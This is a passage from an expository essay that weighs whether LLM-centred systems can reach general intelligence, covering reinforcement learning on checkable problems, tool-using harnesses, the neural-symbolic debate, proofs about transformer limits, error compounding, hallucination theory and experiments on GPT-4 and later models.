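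The essay also doesn't separate neural networks from symbolic AI, the older tradition of explicit rules and logic, as neatly as people on both sides suggest. Deep Blue searched through explicit legal moves. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, first published in *Nature*, points out that Stockfish, today's best chess program, combines a neural network with a tree of allowable moves. In 2025 Sutton told *Nature* that his lesson still applied and that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element" was probably a mistake. He objects to the manual crafting, and a program can search a tree of moves without anyone supplying chess strategy.

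Sutton himself has doubts about LLMs as a route to AGI. R&D World describes him as having reversed course, because he publicly praised the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of LLMs, for arguing their limitations. But Sutton's doubts follow from the lesson of his 2019 essay at least as naturally as other people's enthusiasm for LLMs does. The essay ended by asking for agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered," and a model trained on human writing contains a great deal of what people have discovered.

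### What developers added after GPT-4

From 2024, developers scaled reinforcement learning as well as text prediction. They trained models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with known results or code with tests. This training rewarded correct answers, whereas the human feedback used to train GPT-4 had rewarded answers that people preferred.

In the version that the Chinese company DeepSeek used, the model writes a group of solutions to the same problem, say 16. A program gives each solution $i$ a reward $r_i$ of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then compares each solution with the group:

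$$a_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If 4 of the 16 are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The program adjusts the weights to make the tokens of the right solutions more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. Nobody has to mark the individual steps. But if all 16 solutions are wrong, every score is the same and the model learns nothing from that problem.

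In January 2025 DeepSeek reported applying this method to a model that had only been trained to predict the next token. The model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its written reasoning also grew much longer during training, because longer reasoning led to right answers more often.

The extra length is useful because a transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token. Each token of reasoning adds another run through the layers, and the intermediate results stay in the context window for later runs to use. LLMs trained this way are called reasoning models. When OpenAI announced its first, o1, in September 2024, it reported that accuracy kept rising both with more reinforcement learning and with more computation at answer time. The answer-time gains took a lot of computation, though. The model scored 74%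 on AIME with one attempt per problem, 83% when it took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when a second program chose among 1,000.

In February 2025, OpenAI published a comparison that separates the effect of scaling next-token training from that of reasoning. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model at the time and did not write out long reasoning before answering, while o3-mini was a small model that did. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the earlier GPT-4o scored 9.3%, GPT-4.5 scored 36.7% and o3-mini scored 87.3%. On a multilingual test of general knowledge, GPT-4.5 scored higher than o3-mini, 85.1% to 81.1%. Scaling next-token training still produced gains in 2025, but reasoning produced far larger ones in competition mathematics, and at lower cost.

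The next addition was tools. A model with access to a Python interpreter can write a program, run it and read the result, so it no longer has to do exact arithmetic in its own layers. OpenAI reported in April 2025 that access to Python raised its model o4-mini's score on AIME 2025 from 92.7% to 99.5%. This gain is smaller than the 30 points that Goertzel described for GPT-4 on the MATH problems, partly because o4-mini's score was already close to the maximum. In ordinary programming, the developer Willison found that a good reasoning model able to read and run code could diagnose even the worst bugs in large codebases.

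Willison defines an agent as an LLM that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. A harness provides the loop and carries out the tool calls the model writes. Long tasks overflow the context window, so the harness may also replace old material with a summary, save notes in files or give a subtask to a second copy of the model with an empty window. A harness helps much more on some tasks than on others. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, but 99.9% when the ARC Prize Foundation ran it with a harness that used OpenAI's context-management features. Whether saved notes count as memory or learning is a separate dispute.

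These gains can't be added together, because each stage depends on the others. Brockman told an interviewer that better next-token training makes all the later steps easier, since the model starts out more capable and needs fewer mistakes to learn. This is because, under the reward calculation, the model can learn only from problems where at least one of its 16 attempts is right, and a stronger starting model manages that on more problems.

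### New abilities or sharper ones?

If reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally, Goertzel can still argue that the training text determines the model's scope. If reinforcement learning creates new abilities, the scope can grow through practice, without new human examples.

A group led by Yang Yue at Tsinghua University tested this in 2025 with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is right. If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of success, then

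$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds 2% of the time will almost certainly find a solution within 256 attempts. The group compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with many attempts the original models caught up and then solved more of the problems. The researchers concluded that training had mostly made the models more likely to produce solutions they could already reach, while making some rarer solutions harder to find. A lucky guess can count as a success in competition mathematics, where answers are often short numbers, but the original models also caught up on programming problems, where a guess is much less likely to pass the tests.

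Researchers at Nvidia reached the opposite conclusion in the same year. They trained a small model for much longer, over more than 2,000 steps, on a mixture of mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. It then solved some kinds of puzzle that the original model had failed on every attempt. Since a model learns nothing from a group of 16 failed attempts, it probably learned from easier problems first and combined what it had learned to solve harder ones later in training.

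Both groups studied models far smaller than today's leading ones, so neither result settles the question for the leading models. Nvidia's longer training is closer to what the large laboratories now do, which favours its result somewhat. The distinction also matters less in practice than in theory. A model that gets a step right once in a thousand attempts can't use that step in a 50-step task. If training raises the rate to 99 in a hundred, the model can use it, and its users gain a new ability even if it was technically present before.

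However, reinforcement learning is limited by what a program can check. Nobody has a test that can grade a new scientific concept or a piece of music as quickly and reliably as a test suite grades code. Goertzel's doubts about creative leaps concern this kind of work, so rapid progress in competition mathematics is weaker evidence against those doubts than it first appears.

### Are today's systems hybrids?

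When a system combines an LLM with a Python interpreter and thousands of lines of ordinary software, its success may no longer count as a success for LLMs. Marcus, who advocates neural-symbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, has pressed this point hardest. After the source code of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code leaked, he pointed in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* to a 3,167-line file near its centre. He described the file as largely one huge set of if-then rules, with 486 branching points and up to 12 levels of nesting. He said the founders of symbolic AI would have recognised this kind of code at once. He concluded that Claude Code is better because it is neural-symbolic, and that it "isn't better because of scaling."

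His classification has support from researchers in the field. The University of Virginia's page on computer scientist Henry Kautz's work, *Neurosymbolic Reasoning*, describes neurosymbolic reasoning as giving LLMs the ability to use formal reasoning tools. Scientific American includes PAL among the hybrids. PAL uses an LLM to turn a question into Python code, runs the code and has the LLM put the answer back into words. Any chatbot with a code interpreter now does much the same.

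But a category this wide is much less interesting. A reader of Marcus's post observed that OpenAI had surrounded even GPT-3 with symbolic software, including simple string matching to detect forbidden text. If that is enough to make a system a hybrid, almost every commercial LLM has been one, and being a hybrid can't explain why Claude Code is better than its predecessors.

The leaked file doesn't provide evidence for Marcus's causal claim. The obvious test would be to run an old model in the new harness and a new model in an old one. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores come close to half of this test, since the model stayed the same and the harness made a large difference. For the other half, Brockman described an OpenAI engineer who had been unable to get the AI to do low-level systems programming, then found that he could give it a design document and watch it build, measure and improve the program.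 According to R&D World, the change came between model versions. Brockman is a company president praising his own product, but his account fits the general record, in which stronger models have gained more from the same kinds of tools. Most likely, both the model and the harness contribute, and a harness as elaborate as Claude Code's would have been of little use with a model from 2020.

Goertzel's definition leads to a different classification. It counts a hybrid as LLM-centred if the LLM coordinates the other parts and interacts with the user, so Claude Code and the chatbots with interpreters still qualify. Claude Code's outer loop is ordinary software that calls the model, but the LLM interprets the request, makes the plan, picks the tool, evaluates the result and decides when to stop. The if-then rules handle the LLM's output roughly as an operating system handles a program's.

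One could argue for the other reading from Goertzel's second criterion, the share of the system's intelligence that comes from the LLM, but such shares have no unit. When a model writes a program that searches a million possibilities and finds the answer, one could credit either the search or the model that wrote the program. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which solves geometry problems from the mathematics Olympiad, is a better candidate for a true hybrid. Its symbolic engine deduces consequences from a diagram by fixed rules, and its language model suggests extra lines and points to draw when the engine gets stuck. Neither part runs the other the way an LLM runs a calculator. However, AlphaGeometry solves only geometry problems, and nobody has shown a system of this design with anything like an LLM's breadth.

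Goertzel can therefore call a machine LLM-centred while Marcus calls it neural-symbolic, and both descriptions can be accurate. If an LLM with tools and a harness becomes as capable as a human, Goertzel's prediction fails, because he included such systems when he made it, but Marcus could claim vindication. If those systems stall, Marcus could say that they had taken only the first step, since *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* calls the neural-symbolic approach a starting point and no panacea. His position is harder to refute than Goertzel's, so its apparent confirmation would be weaker evidence that he was right.

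Supporters of scaling can also argue that tool use supports their view. A Python interpreter contains no theory of chess, grammar or the mind, and models increasingly learn when to use one through reinforcement learning, which is the kind of search and learning Sutton recommended. The 486 branches that Anthropic's programmers wrote are the kind of hand-made structure he expected to help for a while and then get in the way. If he is right, harnesses should become simpler as models improve. Marcus will have the stronger argument if harnesses keep growing more elaborate and removing the rules keeps making the systems worse.

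### The limits of data and money

Marcus argues that scaling is already failing. He says that scaling laws are only observations, like Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip), and that "Moore's Law ran out." His evidence is that Meta's Llama 4 fell below the expected curve and that GPT-5, after years of promotion, was merely "okay". He is right that nothing guarantees the trend, but his examples are weak. One company's poor model may reflect poor engineering, and Epoch's index shows no slowdown since GPT-5. However, the index can't show how much of its rise came from scaling up next-token training and how much came from reinforcement learning, tools and computation at answer time.

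Data is a firmer limit. The last finite row of the table, with 7 trillion parameters, requires 140 trillion tokens. In 2024 Epoch estimated the total stock of usable public text written by people at around 300 trillion, with a wide margin of error. One more tenfold step would need 1,400 trillion. Developers can train on the same text repeatedly, and *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) sets out a version of the Chinchilla formula for this case, in which repeated tokens are worth less and less. It replaces $D$ with an effective amount of data:

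$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

Here $U$ is the number of different tokens, $R$ is the number of times the model sees them again after the first pass, and $R^{*}$ sets how quickly repetition loses its value. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, who introduced this version in 2023, estimated $R^{*}$ at about 15. Four passes through the text are then worth about 3.7 passes' worth of fresh text, and no amount of repetition can be worth more than about 16. The formula is optimistic because it assumes that extra passes never make the model worse at predicting new text, and in practice they can.

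Developers have ways around the shortage. Reinforcement learning needs problems and ways to check the answers, rather than more human prose, and programs can often generate both. Symbolic components can also reduce the number of examples needed. The AI researcher Jiayuan Mao told *Nature*, in the article that Scientific American reprinted, that a pure neural network would need 700,000 examples to answer questions about the positions of coloured objects with 99% accuracy. Her neural-symbolic hybrid needed a tenth as many, and reached 92% with a hundredth. Her task is narrow, and nobody knows whether similar reductions are possible for general knowledge.

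Cost also limits scaling. Epoch estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that it cost more than 100 million dollars. The 7-trillion-parameter model would take nearly 300 times as many operations, or about 30 billion dollars at the same price per operation. The true figure would be lower because chips have become cheaper to use, and an investment of that size is now conceivable. A further step of the same kind would multiply the cost by another factor of 100. The developer must also pay for computation at answer time whenever somebody asks a question. Brockman already cites limited computing power as a reason for OpenAI to concentrate on one line of models, and the company pulled back from its video generator Sora, which was expensive and used a separate design.

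Alexander intends his argument to hold even if one of these limits stops LLMs. He notes that the transformer is nine years old and applies a rule of thumb called Lindy's law, under which the expected wait for something grows with the time already spent waiting. In his version, the chance that a comparable invention arrives within $t$ years is $t/(t+9)$, which is 50% within nine years and 25% within three. Once it arrived, laboratories could immediately train the new design on the computers they had built for LLMs. The calculation is fragile because it depends on the transformer's invention being a typical event and on a second invention of equal importance being enough for AGI. His list of landmark discoveries also includes human feedback in 2022 and long reasoning in 2024, so by his own account progress since GPT-3 has already needed new methods as well as larger models.

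## What mathematics shows about the limits of transformers

Some doubts about LLMs concern what a transformer can compute, whatever its training data. Goertzel writes in his 2023 paper that LLMs used in the ordinary way are not "computationally universal learning machines", as some other kinds of AI are. But he calls the link between this limit and the models' practical failures "fairly indirect", since most tasks they fail at need far less than universal computing power.

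### What a single pass cannot compute

Goertzel's main citation is Hahn (2019), *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, which proves a theorem about two simple tasks. The first, called parity, is deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s has an even number of 1s. The second is checking that nested brackets of two types close in the right order. Both have counterparts in language. Negations cancel out when there is an even number of them, and nested brackets resemble clauses inside clauses.

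Hahn's strongest result is for hard attention, in which each attention head (one of several attention calculations that a layer runs in parallel) uses only the token with the highest score. The proof fixes a small share of the input bits, chosen because they attract high scores, so that the first layer's heads attend to only a few positions. Repeating this for each layer leaves an output that depends on at most $c$ of the remaining bits, where $c$ doesn't grow with input length. So on a long enough input, some bits have no effect on the answer. But flipping any bit changes the parity, so the transformer does no better than chance on such inputs.

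The theorem holds for every possible setting of the weights, so training can't get around it. It assumes that the number of layers and heads stays fixed as the input grows, and that the transformer answers as soon as it has read the input. It also has little bearing on inputs of realistic length. In the proof, removing one layer turns a dependence on $c$ bits into a dependence on $c(2^c kH + 1)$ bits, where $H$ is the number of heads and $k$ is a constant that has to be large. Even if $k$ and $H$ were both 1, removing three layers would raise the limit from 1 bit to 3, then 27, then about 3.6 billion. Real transformers may fail on much shorter inputs, but the theorem doesn't show at what length.

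Real transformers also use soft attention, a weighted average over all the tokens. For soft attention, Hahn proved only that changing one bit in an input of length $n$ alters the final representation by an amount proportional to $1/n$. On long inputs, the model's predictions for even and odd strings become nearly the same, and its loss approaches that of guessing. The model could still put slightly more probability on the right answer every time. In 2022 David Chiang and Peter Cholak constructed a soft-attention transformer with hand-set weights that gets parity right at every length.

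Later proofs show that transformers that answer immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that can be solved by circuits with a fixed number of layers and gates that can take a majority vote. The class includes parity, but if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, it excludes the problem of deciding whether a chain of one-way streets leads from one place to another.

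### What written steps add

Parity is easy for a model that can write out a running tally. Given 1011, it writes "odd, odd, even, odd". Each word depends only on the previous word and the next bit, so the model can produce it in one pass through its layers.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much chain-of-thought steps add to what a transformer can compute, depending on how the number of steps grows with the input length $n$.

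| Steps written before answering | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | Slightly more at best, and still not the one-way street problem |
| In proportion to $n$ | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can, and possibly more |
| A power of $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$ | Exactly the problems that a conventional computer can solve in polynomial time |

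The limits in the upper rows again depend on unproved conjectures. The gains come from having the transformer imitate a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer writes one token for each of the machine's steps and uses attention to look up what it last wrote on a given square of tape. This requires an idealised form of attention, a small change to the standard transformer design, and numbers whose precision grows slowly with the length of the text. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical.

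*Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a proof by Li and colleagues that written steps also help when the network's numbers have finite precision, as they do on real hardware. With no limit on the number of steps, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), which also cites minimum reasoning lengths for several common algorithmic problems. A model that writes less than the minimum can't solve such a problem in general, however well it is trained.

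Hahn's theorem therefore doesn't cover reasoning models.

### A frozen model as a universal computer

These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not whether any real model has them. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) used an existing model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, without changing its weights. He connected it to an external memory through a short program that runs in a loop. The program fetches a prompt from memory, inserts any stored values the prompt refers to, and sends it to the model. It then finds and carries out instructions in the reply, such as "set this variable to 1", and fetches the next prompt.

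Schuurmans used this arrangement to imitate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program written on its tape. The one he chose has only 15 states and two symbols. Each prompt contains the rule for one state and the symbol at the current position on the tape, and the model has to reply with the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. Schuurmans tested all 29 possible cases with random sampling switched off, and the model answered every one correctly. Without random sampling, the same prompt always produces the same reply, so the model can run for any number of steps without a mistake, as long as the memory never fills up.

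He admitted that the behaviour was brittle. Some other models failed, and he couldn't get reliable answers to instructions of the form "if this, then that, otherwise something else". *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) calls the result weaker because it needs outside software to interpret the model's replies, and argues that a model can be universal without external memory.

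Universality is a low bar that even the chip in a cheap phone meets. Flan-U-PaLM applied rules spelled out in its prompts, and any intelligence in the computation would have to come from the person who wrote the program on the tape. To become an AGI, an LLM would have to learn useful procedures in training that nobody had written down, and follow them reliably in unfamiliar situations.

Mathematicians have begun to study whether training can find such procedures. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) claims to prove that transformers can learn step-by-step reasoning that carries over to longer problems, which is a stronger result than showing that suitable weights exist. But proofs about learning require a precisely defined task and a simplified model of training, so they don't guarantee the same result for a model trained on the internet.

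### Do errors compound?

Schuurmans could rule out errors by testing every case, but this is impossible when each step of an argument is new. Goertzel's objection that one bad step ruins the rest therefore applies to ordinary reasoning. LeCun applies the same calculation to individual tokens. If each token has a probability $e$ of leaving the set of correct answers, all $n$ tokens are correct with probability $(1-e)^n$.

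LeCun's posts, reproduced on the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, add that training can reduce the error rate $e$ but can't eliminate the problem. At an error rate of 1%, the formula gives about a 37% chance that 100 tokens are all correct, and about a 1 in 23,000 chance for 1,000 tokens. Models now routinely write correct 1,000-token answers, so either the true error rate is far lower or the formula is wrong.

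LeCun's formula, like Goertzel's, assumes that errors are independent and can't be corrected. LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025). He has kept the conclusion, though, and called autoregressive LLMs "doomed" in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

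Recovery makes a large difference. If the model catches and repairs a share $r$ of its errors, the formula becomes

$$(1-e(1-r))^n$$

If a model makes an error on 1% of steps and repairs nine in ten of those errors, it completes 100 steps correctly about 90% of the time, but 1,000 steps only 37% of the time. This amount of repair lets the model take ten times as many steps before its chance of success falls to a given level, but it doesn't stop the fall.

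Researchers disagree about whether models can repair their own errors. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) holds that a model can't roll back an early mistake. This is true in that it can't delete a token it has already produced, but it can write that an earlier step was wrong and continue from a corrected version. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* points out that the probability of error can then fall as the text gets longer. The model still has to notice the mistake, and a false belief that caused it may also keep the model from noticing it. Running code is a better check because the result doesn't depend on what the model believes.

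Another objection is that most tokens hardly matter. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, cite a measurement that only about 9% of tokens depend strongly on distant context. If only 9 tokens in a 100-token answer can ruin it, and each is wrong 1% of the time, the answer is correct 91% of the time. But those tokens are probably the hard ones. If the average error rate is still 1% and all the errors fall on those nine, each is wrong 11% of the time and the answer is correct only 35% of the time, no better than if every token mattered. The objection holds only if the number of crucial tokens grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues propose this as a hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has yet measured all the quantities in their model on one benchmark.

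They have better evidence against independence. When researchers had a model solve school mathematics problems several times and took the most common answer, accuracy rose by 17.9 percentage points. Voting helps because correct attempts agree, while faulty ones tend to go wrong in different ways. It doesn't help when the model lacks a fact, because every attempt then lacks it.

Errors do still compound. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) reports measurements of error accumulation in the language models of its time. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts LeCun's algebra and treats the remaining question as which formula fits real systems, a question that success rates on long tasks can help answer.

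### Why models invent facts

Goertzel attributes hallucinations, or invented facts, to the way LLMs produce likely text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general explanation that doesn't depend on transformers or on predicting one word at a time. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. When they asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

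Their proof connects writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid ones from the training text and half random errors. A base model, meaning one that has only learned to match its training text, can sort the pile by accepting every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. Then

$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

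Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, and $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is the share of the pile that it sorts wrongly. $|V|/|E|$ is the ratio of possible valid statements to possible errors, which for birthdays is about 1 to 364. $\delta$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies, and is usually small after this stage of training. If a model sorts 10% of the pile wrongly and the last two terms are close to zero, at least about 20% of what it writes is wrong.

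Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can know only the ones it has read. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to invent at least 20% of the birthdays it states. They rely on a standard statistical method that uses the share of items seen once to estimate how often the next item will be new.

The theorem doesn't make hallucination inevitable. A model that always answers "I don't know" invents nothing, although it fails to match the training text. Further training can also teach a model to express uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right then earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. If a wrong answer lost three points,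 guessing would raise the average score only when the guess had more than a 75% chance of being right. The researchers want the main benchmarks to penalize wrong answers more than "I don't know".

This half of their case is an argument about incentives, and the theorem doesn't show how much hallucination would fall if the scoring changed. Another objection concerns how the theory treats truth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a fact is anything that the source of the training documents can contain. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it stated a truth that Wikipedia lacks. The 2025 paper is more flexible because it lets the analyst decide which statements are errors. But a discovery and a fabrication may both be absent from the training text, and a model must be able to tell them apart to extend human knowledge,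 as Goertzel requires.

### How far the proofs reach

None of these theorems establishes Goertzel's conclusion. A transformer that writes enough intermediate steps can in principle carry out any computation, so he can't show from computational limits alone that an LLM-centred system will fall short. His case has to rest on what training teaches the model, and the existing proofs about learning cover only simplified settings. Tools weaken the limits further, since a model that can run Python can compute parity with one line of code. Proofs can establish the minimum resources a problem requires, such as the number of steps, but only experiments can show whether a particular trained system finds the right steps and carries them out.

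## Experiments on GPT-4 and where its failures stand now

The best-known experiments on GPT-4 appeared in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 155-page paper that Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published in March 2023, within days of the model's release. BigDATAwire reported in *Has GPT-4 Ignited the Fuse of Artificial General Intelligence?* (2023) that they had spent six months with an early version while connecting it to the search engine Bing. GPT-4 might have been trained on the questions in ordinary benchmarks, so much of the paper consists of odd tasks that the researchers made up and judged themselves.

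Khaleej Times' *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, a reprint of a New York Times article, describes several of these tasks. When the researchers asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, GPT-4 proposed laying the eggs on the book in three rows and resting the laptop on them as a platform. It also wrote a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many primes and a program that drew a unicorn. When the researchers deleted the code for the unicorn's horn, GPT-4 restored it on request. The unicorn task is the most informative, because a drawing program is mostly shapes and coordinates, and GPT-4 had to identify which shapes were the head.

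The team also scored GPT-4 on 100 programming problems that the website LeetCode had posted after the model's training data ended. GPT-4 solved 38% at the first attempt, about the same share as the site's human users.

Bubeck and colleagues claimed less than their title suggests. According to Maximilian Schreiner in The Decoder, they described GPT-4 as progress towards AGI but said it could not do everything a person can and had no motivation or goals of its own. They also acknowledged that it invented facts and made mathematical mistakes.

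Critics still had good reasons to object. Outsiders couldn't repeat the experiments because they were run on an early version that OpenAI had not yet tuned to avoid harmful content, and Microsoft said the public version was less powerful. Marcus complained in Communications of the ACM that OpenAI had revealed nothing about the training data, which made it impossible to tell problems that were new to the model from ones it had memorized. He also thought the central claim was too vague to test, because a loose enough reading would make a calculator an early, incomplete AGI. Maarten Sap, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the New York Times that the paper described itself as subjective and informal.

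The objection about training data hardly applies to the LeetCode result, since those problems were new. It applies more to the hand-made tasks, though GPT-4 at least had to combine separate sources to write a rhyming proof about primes. Marcus's complaint about vagueness is harder to answer. The paper shows that GPT-4 was far more versatile than earlier models, but none of its experiments could have shown that the word "sparks" was wrong.

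### Planning

Bubeck's team also reported failures. Newport's *ChatGPT Can't Plan. This Matters* describes two of them, from a talk Bubeck gave at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers gave GPT-4 the equation 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 = 92 and asked it to change one number on the left so that the total became 106. The total has to rise by 14, which is two more sevens, so the 4 should become a 6. GPT-4 confidently gave a wrong answer. The researchers also asked for a sensible poem whose last line was the first line backwards. GPT-4 began with "I heard his voice across the crowd" and so had to end with "Crowd the across voice his heard I."

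Both tasks require looking ahead. Newport concluded that models like GPT-4 would never truly plan, however large they became, because information flows through the network in only one direction. One of his readers replied that writing text token by token is itself a loop.

In Communications of the ACM, Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, gave stronger evidence for Newport's side. GPT-4 had improved on simple planning problems. To test whether it was planning or recalling similar plans, Kambhampati replaced the names of the actions and objects with meaningless ones, which leaves the logic of a problem unchanged. GPT-4's performance collapsed, while ordinary planning programs were unaffected.

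In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) repeated this kind of test on later models. They generated 360 new problems in eight domains, including stacking blocks, delivering goods and the box-pushing game Sokoban. Some of the block problems had 477 blocks and needed more than 1,000 steps. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The table shows how many problems each system solved.

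| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best conventional planner tested | 234 | 234 |

GPT-4 would probably have done no better than GPT-4.1, which is a later and stronger model. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are reasoning models, and Corrêa and colleagues attribute GPT-5's large improvement to its training for reasoning.

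Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised a familiar domain, such as Sokoban, behind the random names, which might have let it reuse remembered strategies. But it recognised only four of the eight domains, and with random names it solved seven fewer problems both in those four and in the other four. So recognition can't explain most of its success.

This failure is close to solved for problems with exact rules, because the models themselves improved, not because they were given a tool. But the LLMs need large clusters, while conventional planners typically find a plan in seconds on one processor core. Conventional planners also remain well ahead at finding the shortest plan.

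In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models broke down on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between three pegs, as the number of discs grew. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Marcus took this as strong evidence against LLMs as a route to AGI, though he conceded that many people also fail with eight discs, which require 255 moves. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, models wrote several valid plans longer than 200 steps, including one of 1,729 steps by GPT-5, so length alone no longer makes these models fail.

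### Other people's beliefs

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel. In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski tested it in GPT-3.5 using short stories. In one, a woman finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model predicted that she would expect chocolate. It solved 92% of such tasks, about as many as a nine-year-old. Goertzel doubted that this was a general ability, because many similar puzzles are online.

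Goertzel preferred a harder test, ToMi, which Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022) had used in *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*. A program generates the stories and adds irrelevant details. In one, Nathan leaves the garden, Noah moves a banana from the basket to a suitcase, and the question is where Nathan will look for it. Other questions ask what one character thinks another believes. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing gives 50%. GPT-3 got 90–100% on questions about where objects really were, but at best 60% on questions about beliefs. It seemed to name the object's latest location by default, which is right only when the character saw the move. He quotes an updated version of the paper in which GPT-4 also scored 60%.

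GPT-5 does far better on a closely related task. An experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adapted a test on which adults show the "curse of knowledge", meaning that knowing where an object is distorts their estimate of where someone else will look for it. The researchers ran 1,350 trials on five OpenAI models. GPT-5 gave nearly 100% probability to the container that matched the character's belief, whether or not it was given the true location. GPT-4o was erratic, giving that container 43% in one condition and about 77% in others. GPT-5 showed none of the bias, though its certainty isn't very human.

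Models can therefore solve simple false-belief puzzles on their own, but they still make errors on broader tests. On *OmniToM* (2026), a benchmark that requires models to state characters' beliefs explicitly, GPT-5 scores from about 73 to 96, depending on the kind of story and the aspect of the belief. All of these tests use short written stories, so success on them doesn't show that a model can follow what a real person believes over weeks of working together.

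### Space and pictures

Goertzel also cites StepGame, a test of spatial reasoning on which ChatGPT answered fewer than half the questions correctly. Each story describes where objects are relative to one another ("Y is below L and to the right"). The model has to choose which of nine relations holds between two objects that the story never compares directly, which requires combining several statements and ignoring irrelevant ones.

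*Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reproduces results for GPT-4. Its accuracy was 100% on questions that needed one statement, 55% on those that needed three and 40% on those that needed five. On chains of six to ten statements it averaged 32%, or 76% when prompted to reason step by step. The model could evidently carry out most of the individual steps, but didn't do so reliably unless it wrote them down. The scores at each length are all multiples of five, which suggests that the researchers tried only about 20 questions per length.

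Placing the objects in a story on a grid improves results further. In *Spatial Reasoning via Modality Switching Between Language and Symbolic Representations*, Rajpal, Premsri and Kordjamshidi (2026) had an LLM extract the spatial relations from each story and a Python program place the objects on a grid. The model then answered from the grid instead of the prose, which improved results on StepGame by up to 42%. The gain was only up to 5% on ReSQ, a set of descriptions written by people, where no question needs more than two steps. Rajpal and colleagues write that even strong LLMs struggle with such tests without special prompts or written reasoning. Written steps and tools have therefore reduced the failure on text.

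The gap is wider with pictures. In *LEGO-Puzzles* (2025), models had to choose the building steps that lead from one picture to another and put them in order. Five human experts made no mistakes at any sequence length. Commercial models, including GPT-5, got no sequence of seven or eight steps entirely right, although about 65% of the steps they chose overlapped with the correct ones. GPT-5 usually went wrong in choosing the steps, before ordering them. This weakness persisted in 2025 models, even as planning from exact written rules improved sharply.

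### Two pieces of arithmetic

One of Goertzel's examples comes from an American contest for high-school pupils. The least common multiple of $n$ and 18 is 180, the greatest common divisor of $n$ and 45 is 15, and the question asks for the sum of $n$'s digits. Factorising the numbers solves it:

- $18 = 2 \times 3^2$ and $180 = 2^2 \times 3^2 \times 5$. Since 18 has only one factor of 2 and none of 5, $n$ must supply $2^2$ and 5.
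- $45 = 3^2 \times 5$ and $15 = 3 \times 5$, so $n$ has exactly one factor of 3.

Hence $n = 4 \times 3 \times 5 = 60$, and its digits sum to 6.

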